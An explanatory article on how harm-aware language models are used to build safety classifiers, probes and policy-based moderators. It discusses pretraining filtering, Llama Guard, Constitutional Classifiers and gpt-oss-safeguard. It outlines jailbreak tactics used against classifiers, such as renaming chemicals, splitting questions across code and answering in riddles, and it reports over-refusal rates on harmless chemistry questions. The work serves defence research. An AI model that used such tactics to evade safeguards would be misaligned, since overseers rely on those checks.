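# Models that know harmful content, and their use in building safety classifiers and red-team data

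## What does it mean for a model to know harmful content, and who needs such a model?

Developers use language models for much of the work of keeping other language models safe. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Developers use these models to screen what users ask a chatbot and what it answers, and to moderate posts on online platforms. They also use them to write sample threats and dangerous requests for training screening software, to attack a new product before its release, and to judge whether an attack succeeded. All of these jobs involve harmful text. A model is harm-fluent if it can recognise, explain or write such text.

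Some developers remove harmful text from their training data so that their models never learn it. This could deprive safety researchers of tools they need, depending on what harm-fluency consists of and when a model acquires it.

### From raw text to a refusing assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers an enormous corpus and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, until the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) as well as it can. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example. Beam, whose weights anyone may download, was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific documents. It then went through a shorter stage called midtraining, with more science and programming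 and much longer inputs.

Assistant training then teaches the base model to follow instructions, through example conversations and through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers. Harmlessness training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. For Beam, Reflection AI trained a separate safety model from the same pretrained starting point and merged its behaviour with that of a model trained for coding and reasoning. In each round of building the safety data, the team trained a model, generated prompts to draw harmful answers or needless refusals from it, and added the prompts that worked to the next round's data. A second model filtered out draft answers that complied with harmful requests or refused benign ones. So even fairly ordinary harmlessness training needed a supply of harmful prompts and a judge that could tell good refusals from bad.

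A developer can also leave out harmlessness training. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a helpful-only model as one optimised for helpfulness without any optimisation for harmlessness. Such a model answers requests that a released assistant would refuse, and developers normally keep it in-house.

A safety classifier is a model that scores a prompt, a response or a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, usually so that software can block the harmful ones. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures, and the attackers can be people or other models. A jailbreak is an input that gets past the system's safeguards. A pretraining filter removes chosen documents or tokens from the corpus before pretraining begins.

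### Recognition, technical knowledge and willingness

Anthropic's summary of its own research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), illustrates the line between permitted and prohibited content with a recipe for mustard, which is allowed, and a recipe for mustard gas, a chemical weapon, which is not. A newspaper reader can tell the two apart without knowing how to make the weapon, and a chemist who does know can decline to explain. Recognising harmful content, having the technical knowledge behind it and being willing to write it out are separate in people, and the evidence suggests they are separate in models too.

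Models have some ability to recognize harmful requests before any assistant training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, Tsatsos trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones using the model's internal activations as it processed them. The prompts came from XSTest, which uses alarming words in both safe prompts, such as one about killing a Python process (a running computer program), and unsafe ones, such as one about killing a person. He measured success by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen unsafe prompt higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing yields 0.5. The probes reached 0.88 to 0.93, while the best classifier that saw only the text of the prompt reached 0.73.

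That gap shrank on prompts from another source, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. He did not test behaviour, so the result shows that a base model contains information about harmfulness, but not that the model can use it.

Models get most of their technical knowledge from pretraining, and developers can filter out a subject at that stage without necessarily affecting what the model learns about others. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical tokens from the corpus as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. By their measure, their largest filtered models did about as well on medicine as unfiltered models trained with 7,000 times less compute. They could still align the filtered models on medical topics, which suggests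 that a model can learn how to behave when a subject comes up without mastering it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and found that the resulting models could still use such information when it was supplied in the prompt.

Willingness is the least settled of the three in a base model. The model tends to continue the text it is given, whether that is the opening of a refusal or of a manual. Earlier work that Tsatsos cites found structure related to refusal in base models as well, but a firm disposition to refuse or comply comes mostly from later training.

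That later training seems to leave the model's ability to recognize harmful content intact. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined three chat models and found that activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster mainly by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, they cluster mainly by whether the model will refuse. To test whether harmfulness and refusal were really separate, the researchers took harmless requests and appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. When they pushed the activations along the "harmful" direction, the model tended to answer yes. When they pushed along the "refusal" direction, it answered no, as if declining the question, which suggests that the refusal signal alone did not change its judgement of the request.

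Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal representation of whether they were harmful. This is the best reason in their work to expect that a helpful-only model still represents harmful content as harmful. However, they tested small open models that they had fine-tuned adversarially, and the helpful-only models that large developers build may differ.

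A model can also be willing to do something harmful but unable to do it. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign on its own. The fully trained version refused, so its response did not show what it could have done. The helpful-only version did not refuse, but it fell well short of the capability an autonomous operation would need. A developer can also withhold an ability without changing the model. The same year, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 has added safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted for a few trusted partners.

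### What each job requires

A classifier that sits between users and a chatbot has to allow a question about grinding mustard seed and block one about mustard gas. If the user names the weapon, the classifier only needs to recognize the name. But users trying to get past the classifier avoid naming it. In Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025, one of the more successful tactics was to replace the name of a dangerous chemical with an innocent word. A classifier that had learned only the vocabulary would let such a message through, but one with some knowledge of chemistry might detect that the procedure doesn't suit the ingredient. It doesn't matter whether the underlying model would comply with a harmful request, because the classifier outputs only a score.

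The model that writes the classifier's training examples does need to be willing to produce harmful text. Sharma and colleagues start from a constitution, a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. Their example for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and prohibits help with purifying restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model then writes requests and answers of both kinds. In the mustard case, it must write plenty of text about both the condiment and the weapon. An assistant that refused to write about the weapon would leave the classifier without harmful examples to learn from. The model must also know enough to make the harmful text realistic, though it is less clear whether a recipe in that text has to work. A plausible but faulty one might teach the classifier just as well, since the classifier only needs to learn what such text looks like.

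After an attack, a grader decides whether the chatbot gave away anything useful. For a question about mustard gas, the grader must be able to tell a detailed answer from a vague one, which seems to require expertise. Sharma and colleagues avoid much of that need by having helpful-only models answer the forbidden questions first. They turn those answers into a checklist, and the grader looks for the listed points in the attacker's result. Most of the knowledge is therefore in the reference answers. Red-teamers quickly found that rambling outputs scored points through sheer length, and that the checklist had trouble separating ordinary background from information somebody could act on.

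A model that grades submissions also needs some willingness to process harmful content, though perhaps not much. In the 2025 challenge, Anthropic used a prompted Claude model as the grader, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions (10% on one question). The company estimates that a rerun would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions.

### Measuring a classifier

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that a classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

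It matters which of these metrics a developer reports. Suppose a classifier has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful. It catches 90 of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its recall is 90%, its precision is 15% and its F1 is 0.26. On a test set that is half harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. Benchmarks often contain a much larger share of harmful items than real traffic does, so a classifier can have a high F1 on a benchmark even if most of the messages it flags in a product are harmless.

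Every classifier that produces a score needs a threshold, and moving that threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The first system that Sharma and colleagues gave red-teamers to test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. For a later version, they chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits, such as 5% on one set of everyday single-turn questions. That version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for a newer design.

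A false-positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless items are in the test. A nervous parent's question about household chemicals, for example, is harder to classify correctly than a cooking question, though both are harmless. At their default threshold, the probes Tsatsos trained flagged 0% to 3% of everyday instructions, 29% to 42% of benign requests that sound dangerous, and 59% to 81% of toxic requests.

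### Toxic language and hazardous knowledge

"Harmful content" covers two different things. Toxic language is language such as slurs, threats and coded insults, where the harm lies in addressing the words to someone. Hazardous technical knowledge, such as the recipe for mustard gas, is information that could help a person build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and it may be written as neutrally as a textbook.

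Filtering pretraining data has had different effects for hazardous knowledge and for toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models did poorly on questions about the removed material and showed no loss elsewhere. They also resisted attempts to reteach it over as many as 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025) separately filtered out toxic and generally harmful text. After safety training, their filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. Both groups suspected that a model has to understand bad behaviour in order to avoid it.

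O'Brien and colleagues propose a way to reconcile these results. Toxicity and readiness to comply are propensities that require no precise knowledge, so a model can develop them even after the worst documents are removed from its training data. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the corpus, so removing that share keeps the model from learning them. This is a sensible guess, and they present it as speculation. They tested models without instruction training and used multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model that lacks knowledge of biological weapons could still recognise a request for one, as a classifier must.

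Developers who filter pretraining data also differ in what they remove. Reflection AI removed personal data and sexually explicit and similar material from Beam's corpus, and left filters aimed at individual harms for the future. O'Brien's team instead targeted biology and left toxic language in. A filtered model may therefore lack abusive vocabulary, weapons science, or some of both, and each gap would affect different safety tasks. This leaves open what a developer may remove from pretraining data if safety work needs models that recognise harm and, for some tasks, models that will write it.

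## Which model makes the best starting point for a safety classifier?

Developers usually build a safety classifier by fine-tuning a pretrained language model, which means training it a little further on labelled examples so that it recognises harm. The starting model could be a base model, an assistant that refuses harmful requests, a helpful-only model, or the same model that the classifier protects. If base models work best, their pretraining data may matter for the classifiers built from them.

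### Llama Guard and the next token

A developer can turn a language model into a classifier by writing a prompt that stops where the verdict should come, then comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "safe" and "unsafe" as the next token. Meta popularised this design in December 2023 with *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). It started from Llama 2 7B, the smallest of three available sizes, mainly to keep the classifier cheap to run. Meta had chosen not to filter toxic text out of Llama 2's pretraining data, partly so that the model could help with tasks like hate-speech classification.

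Inan and colleagues criticized existing moderation services for enforcing one fixed policy, running on small models and not distinguishing between users, who typically ask for information, and chatbots, which supply it. Llama Guard's prompt template addresses the fixed policy and the lack of distinction between users and chatbots. It contains an instruction to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation and the required output format. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct verdict is "safe" for the question and "unsafe", under criminal planning, for the reply.

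The first token of the output gives the verdict. If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories. Developers can use the probability of that first token as a score and set a threshold on it. Meta's own list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. To make the model follow whatever list it receives, the team sometimes deleted the violated category from a training prompt and changed the correct answer to "safe".

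The training set was small. The team took opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset about harmlessness and used an internal Llama model to write replies, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labelled the resulting 13,997 prompt-response pairs. Three quarters of the pairs were used for training, and one pass through them took 500 steps on a single machine with eight processors.

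Inan and colleagues compared the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all recall levels and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts from its own test set, against 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation service. That comparison favours Llama Guard, since the same team labelled its training and test data under the same policy. On OpenAI's dataset, with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's service scored 0.856. Adding category descriptions and two to four examples per category to the prompt raised Llama Guard's score to 0.872.

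Llama Guard's roughly 10,500 training examples can't have taught it much about the world. The weapons category, which covers explosives and biological and chemical weapons as well as guns, had only 166 prompts in the whole dataset, and Llama Guard still scored 0.798 on it. The score is imprecise because only about 40 of those prompts were left for testing, but most of the classifier's knowledge of weapons presumably came from Llama 2. Inan and colleagues warn that pretraining data limits Llama Guard's common-sense knowledge and that it may make wrong judgments on matters outside that data.

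The team also tested Llama 2 7B without fine-tuning and recorded its score as zero because it produced only malformed outputs. This shows that the base model couldn't follow the template, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes that Tsatsos trained on other base models suggest that much of the information needed to distinguish them is present before fine-tuning.

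### What developers build on now

According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), the prevailing safety classifier is still a dedicated language model that checks a prompt, and sometimes a response, against a list of hazards. Google built its ShieldGemma classifiers on Gemma, its family of open models. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) describes two others in wide use: WildGuard, built on Mistral-7B, and Llama Guard 3, built on Llama 3.1.

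Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, follows the same pattern with the Qwen3 models. *SalamahBench* (2026), a test of Arabic-language safety, describes two variants of Qwen3Guard, each in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). One variant writes out a verdict, a category and, for responses, whether the chatbot refused. The other adds two small classifiers to the model and updates the verdict after every token. Both can return "controversial" as well as "safe" and "unsafe", so a strict product can block controversial content and a lenient one can allow it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that the written-verdict models had the top score on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks and that the 0.6-billion-parameter version rivalled larger models.

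Some developers start with much smaller models called encoders, which process a whole text at once and don't generate text. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) lists two examples. Meta built PromptGuard, which has 86 million parameters, from a multilingual encoder called mDeBERTa-v3. The security company ProtectAI built a detector with 184 million parameters from a related encoder. Both are meant to detect jailbreaks or prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model processes), which is a narrower task than judging whether an answer would help someone make a weapon.

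Developers nearly always begin with a general-purpose pretrained model, but that doesn't show which kind of model works best. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) points out that published comparisons of guard models change several factors at once, such as the base model, the training data and the fine-tuning method. A higher score for one guard model could therefore come from any of these.

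### Scoring an answer as it appears

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers paper provides cleaner evidence because Sharma and colleagues varied one factor at a time. Their input classifier works much like Llama Guard. Its prompt describes the task, includes the conversation and ends partway through a sentence about whether the dialogue was harmful, so the next token gives the classification.

Classifying outputs is harder because chatbots show their answers word by word, and a classifier that waits for the last word lets the user read everything first. Sharma and colleagues therefore added a value head, a single linear layer that turns the model's internal activations at each token into one number, z. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts z into an estimated probability that the complete answer will be harmful, based on the prefix, the part written so far. The estimate is updated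 after each token, and if it crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer.

For an answer of T tokens, with a label y that is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, training minimises this loss:

L = λ × L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, pₖ), summed over k = 1 to T

Here pₖ is the estimate after k tokens, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log(p) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. If an answer is harmful, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Summing over every prefix trains the classifier to reach the right verdict as early as it can.

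The other term, L_NTP, is the ordinary next-token loss from pretraining, and λ sets its weight. Sharma and colleagues include it as regularisation, which discourages the model from fitting its training examples too narrowly. It keeps the classifier working as a language model while it learns to score. As the formula stands, the term covers both harmful and harmless answers, so the classifier is also trained to predict some harmful text, even though it won't be used to write any.

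There is a mismatch between this loss and how the system runs. Once the system has stopped an answer, a lower score on a later token cannot undo the decision. What matters in use is the highest score so far. Training on the highest score alone tends to be unstable, however, because only one token in each answer then provides a learning signal. The team's solution was to blend the two:

pₖ = (1 − ω) × σ(zₖ) + ω × max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₖ))

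The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. In a test on about 10,000 jailbreak outputs, the finished system blocked 96.7%. In 1.17% of the attempts, it stopped the answer only after harmful information had appeared.

Sharma and colleagues also found that next-token prediction beat the value head for both the input and output classifiers, with a larger gap for the input classifier. They suggest that next-token prediction is closer to what the model did in pretraining, adds no new parameters that could overfit, and lets the prompt explain the task. They still used the value head for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler. If their explanation is right, a classifier does better when its format lets it use more of what the model learned in pretraining, which is one reason to consider that learning when choosing a starting model.

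### Base, harmless or helpful-only

To find the best starting point, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers for chemical-weapons content from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The versions were the base model, an assistant with harmlessness training, and a model with further, helpful-only training. The data and hyperparameters (training settings) were the same for all three.

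Of the three versions, the base model produced the best input classifier and the best output classifier. Sharma and colleagues think that assistant training leaves a model with a definition of harm that conflicts with the one in the constitution. For example, an assistant may have learned to treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, while this constitution covers only chemical weapons. They call base models "the most-malleable starting point" and used the base version of Haiku for their later system.

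This explanation is plausible for the harmless assistant but weaker for the helpful-only model, whose training should have made it less inclined to object to explosives. The paper says only that the reasons are probably similar. Helpful-only training may create the opposite bias, towards treating a dangerous question as an ordinary request to answer. The shared hyperparameters may also have happened to suit the base model. One way to check would be to write a constitution that matches the assistant's existing idea of harm and see whether the gap closes.

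An older result from Llama Guard suggests that earlier safety training can sometimes help. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama Guard and plain Llama 2 7B on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations labelled under a different policy. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the data to match Llama 2's performance with all of it. Its earlier training may have helped because it taught the model to apply whatever policy appeared in the prompt, whereas an assistant's safety training teaches it to act on a single policy.

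For classifiers, the evidence favours starting with a model that hasn't yet been trained on what to refuse. Willingness to write harmful text gave no advantage here. Sharma and colleagues tested only one model on one subject. All three versions of the model had the same pretraining, so the experiment can't show whether a base model trained without any text about chemical weapons would have done worse.

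### Harmful knowledge or ordinary chemistry?

Comparing models of different sizes is a more indirect way to study the effect of knowledge, since larger models learn more from pretraining. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, with the same hyperparameters and amount of training data. At a given false-positive rate, larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on kinds of attack missing from their training data.

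With Haiku-sized classifiers, the full system stopped over 95% of attacks whose type was not in its training data, compared with 14% for the assistant alone. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the assistant. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions written by experts.

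The researchers suggest that the gap arises because a classifier may not know enough to judge complicated technical material. In support, they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of jailbreaks. The problem is milder for ordinary users. In 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs, the assistant refused 3.6% on its own and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

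The GPQA questions are harmless and the classifier seems to lack knowledge of chemistry, so this result doesn't prove that a classifier needs to know about weapons. To clear a question that asks for the product of a five-step synthesis, for example, a classifier has to work out roughly what the product is, which takes general chemistry, and then whether it is a restricted chemical. The second step does need some hazardous knowledge, though perhaps not much. Anthropic's constitution defines its restricted chemicals by the public schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and recognising a substance from a published list is much easier than knowing how to make or disperse it.

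The improvement in catching jailbreaks is ambiguous in the same way. Many of the attacks used ciphers, translation or paraphrase, and a larger model handles all of these better regardless of what it knows about weapons. General language ability, chemistry knowledge and hazardous knowledge all increase with model size, so these results can't show which of them caused the improvement. A cleaner experiment would compare two base models of equal size, both trained thoroughly on chemistry but only one trained on text about chemical weapons.

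### Reading the guarded model itself

A classifier built as a separate model has to process every conversation a second time, even though the chatbot's activations already contain much of the information the classifier needs. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes a system whose first classifier uses those activations directly, so that classifier's starting point is the chatbot itself.

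Attacks on the earlier system prompted the redesign. Some attackers scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to put it back together, which got past the input classifier. Others told the model to answer in riddles or use innocent names for chemicals, so the output looked harmless by itself. Anthropic's first fix was an exchange classifier, a single model that judges the answer alongside the prompt. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

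The next step was a cascade, in which a small classifier screened everything and passed the suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to a larger one that made the decision. A flag from the small classifier leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so its false alarms cost money but don't bother users. With a newer model and more efficient software, the cascade cut computing costs by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

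Linear probes then replaced the small classifier. At each token, the probe multiplies each of the guarded model's activations, from all layers, by a learned weight and sums the results into one score. Anthropic estimates that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

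Two changes to training made the probes much better. Anthropic averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a flag. It also weighted each token's loss by the exponential of its score, so that tokens that look harmless add almost nothing to the loss, while a confident flag on a harmless answer adds a large penalty. This weighting helps because the labels apply to whole answers, and a harmful answer and a harmless one can open with the same polite sentence. A loss that treats all prefixes equally pushes the score for that sentence towards 0.5, even though nothing in it is harmful. For probes, the weighted loss worked better than the blended loss from the earlier system.

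On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, the best probe outperformed the small external classifier and nearly matched one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more benign scientific requests. Probes and external classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The final system runs a probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. It then bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

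In December 2025 Anthropic ran this system in the background on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. It used about an eighth as much compute as the earlier cascade and a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. The table gives Anthropic's figures for all four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

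| System | Computing cost, relative to the first system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The paper's introduction compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which makes the improvement look larger than it probably was. Anthropic's later version of the two-classifier design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and two of the systems in the table refused less than the final one. The clearest gain is the lower cost. The final system's lower vulnerability rate is based on one successful attack in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate, the expected number would have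 been between one and two.

A classifier built on probes also depends on what the guarded model has learned. If a developer filters text about chemical weapons out of that model's pretraining data, the probe may have less information about them. The filtered model could also reveal less, so the loss might not matter much. It would matter more if users could supply the missing information, as O'Brien's team did when they put facts about biological threats into the prompts of their filtered models.

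### Why small false-positive rates matter

When harmful exchanges are rare, the small difference between the published refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.05% changes precision a great deal. In an invented example, a service handles one million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95 of those. The two refusal rates can be used as false-positive rates, which is nearly correct when harm is so rare.

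At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, the classifier wrongly flags about 3,800 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Its precision is 95 ÷ (95 + 3,800), or about 2.4%, so around 40 of every 41 flags are mistakes. At 0.05%, it wrongly flags about 500, and precision rises to about 16%. At 0.073%, Anthropic's own figure for the older design, precision would be about 11.5%.

Catching the last five harmful exchanges would hardly change these figures. At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, a classifier that caught all 100 would still have a precision of only 2.6%. Judged by precision, a good starting model is valuable largely because it helps the classifier clear harmless exchanges, including hard ones like the GPQA questions. But the missed exchanges matter too, because if one of the five contained a working route to a weapon, it could do far more harm than thousands of needless refusals.

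### Predicting how good a probe will be

If the guarded model limits how good a probe can be, developers would like to know that limit in advance. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and one million labelled examples. Their six tasks included spotting harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and false statements.

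Wu and Wei first had to build harder datasets, because on many public safety datasets a classifier can tell the label from the words alone. Probes come close to a perfect score on them after 32 examples. Wu and Wei used pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, one text is a request for a home printer that makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the other is the same request about stage money. The ease of public tests may help explain why a Qwen3Guard model with 0.6 billion parameters can rival larger ones on benchmarks, even though Anthropic kept finding that size helped.

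Wu and Wei measured error as 1 minus AUC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. With plenty of labels, the error for a model with N billion parameters followed a power law:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

On the task of judging whether statements were true, the Qwen2.5 models with Anthropic's probe design gave A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Each doubling of model size therefore cut the error by about 14%, and the error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest. The same form fitted all six tasks, including detecting harmful requests, but the constants differed by task and model family.

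Larger models also needed fewer labels. A second formula describes how the error falls from 0.5 towards E(N) as the number of labels, D, grows:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B ÷ (B + D × √N)

The last fraction is the share of the possible improvement that the probe has yet to make, and B is a constant fitted to each family and task. On the truth task, the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 labels to make half of the possible improvement, and the largest needed about 240. The formulas Wu and Wei fitted to the smaller models in a family predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. A developer planning a monitor for a new kind of harm could use the formulas to decide how many examples to collect.

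Wu and Wei's comparison of base and assistant models complicates the advice to start from a base model. On the truth task, probes on the assistant versions of Qwen2.5 had lower error than probes on the base versions at every size, and assistant training also helped with OLMo-3, another open family. But on two larger Qwen assistants, the error was slightly higher than expected for a base model. A probe leaves the model's weights unchanged and only requires that the model contain the relevant information, so a bias about what to refuse may harm a probe less than a fine-tuned classifier. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal are separate inside chat models. Still, judging truth is a different task from judging harm, and Wu and Wei leave the comparison on the other tasks for future work.

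They also found that probe error kept falling as pretraining went on, so at least some of what a probe uses comes from continued training on text. It is harder to tell which text matters. On the truth task, doubling a model's size cut the error by 24% in the Qwen3.5 family but only 7% in Ministral-3. The two families differ in training text, architecture and training method, and any of these could explain the gap.

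## How do large models moderate content from a written policy?

A developer can also skip the training and put the rules in the prompt. A prompted classifier is a general model that receives a written policy and an item, such as a post or a chatbot's answer, and returns a label. To change the rules, the developer edits the policy instead of collecting new examples and retraining the model. But a policy that defines hate speech can't list every word and allusion people use to express it, so the model must already have learned many of them.

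### From GPT-4 to gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a procedure for online platforms. Policy experts write a policy and label a small number of examples, called the "golden set". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts prompt GPT-4 to explain its labels, look for ambiguity in the policy and reword it. They repeat these steps until they are satisfied.

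Suppose a policy bans instructions for using weapons, and the experts have marked a museum's account of how soldiers loaded muskets as acceptable. GPT-4 flags the account, and its explanation shows that the policy has no exception for history. The experts can add one and rerun the test the same day. OpenAI claimed that this procedure cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours and spared human moderators some exposure to disturbing material. A high-traffic platform could then use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model.

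According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, OpenAI found that GPT-4 judged content about as well as lightly trained human moderators. Well-trained moderators beat it in every area tested, though often by a small margin. OpenAI also warned that biases from the model's training could affect its labels, and advised platforms to keep people checking them.

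In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models for moderating content from a written policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. They are versions of its gpt-oss models, whose pretraining data OpenAI had filtered to remove hazardous biology. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and then gives its conclusion. The developer can read the reasoning, which helps when a policy needs rewording.

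The design comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained the model behind it by giving it policies and items to label, and rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. Safety Reasoner can therefore apply a policy it has never seen, though it was trained extensively on applying other policies.

Reasoning about every message would be slow and expensive. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers with high recall and sends only what they flag to Safety Reasoner. When it launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power.

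OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the online-safety organisation ROOST, recommends that other platforms use a similar arrangement. ROOST's open-source software Osprey applies fixed rules, such as keyword matches, to platform events as they happen. A platform can have Osprey handle the clear cases and call gpt-oss-safeguard only for ambiguous ones, such as satire or coded language.

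### Writing a policy for a model

The guide divides a policy prompt into instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and short borderline examples. One of OpenAI's ready-made policies, on dangerous activities for teenagers, shows why such examples help. It allows "Where can I buy Benadryl?" but not the same question from someone who wants to try the Benadryl challenge, a social-media dare to take too much of the allergy drug. A filter for the word "Benadryl" would treat both questions the same way.

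OpenAI advises against vague words like "generally" in policies and suggests sending unclear cases to a person. It also recommends asking the model for a short rationale that cites the relevant rule, which it finds makes the model reason more carefully. gpt-oss-safeguard can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens work best. Putting several policies in one prompt causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy.

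In OpenAI's own main test, each prompt contained several policies. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counts an item as correct only if the model's labels match the reference labels under all of them. The report also gives F1 scores on ToxicChat and on a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022. For comparison, OpenAI tested Safety Reasoner, the original gpt-oss models and gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

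| Model | Correct under all policies | F1, OpenAI's 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

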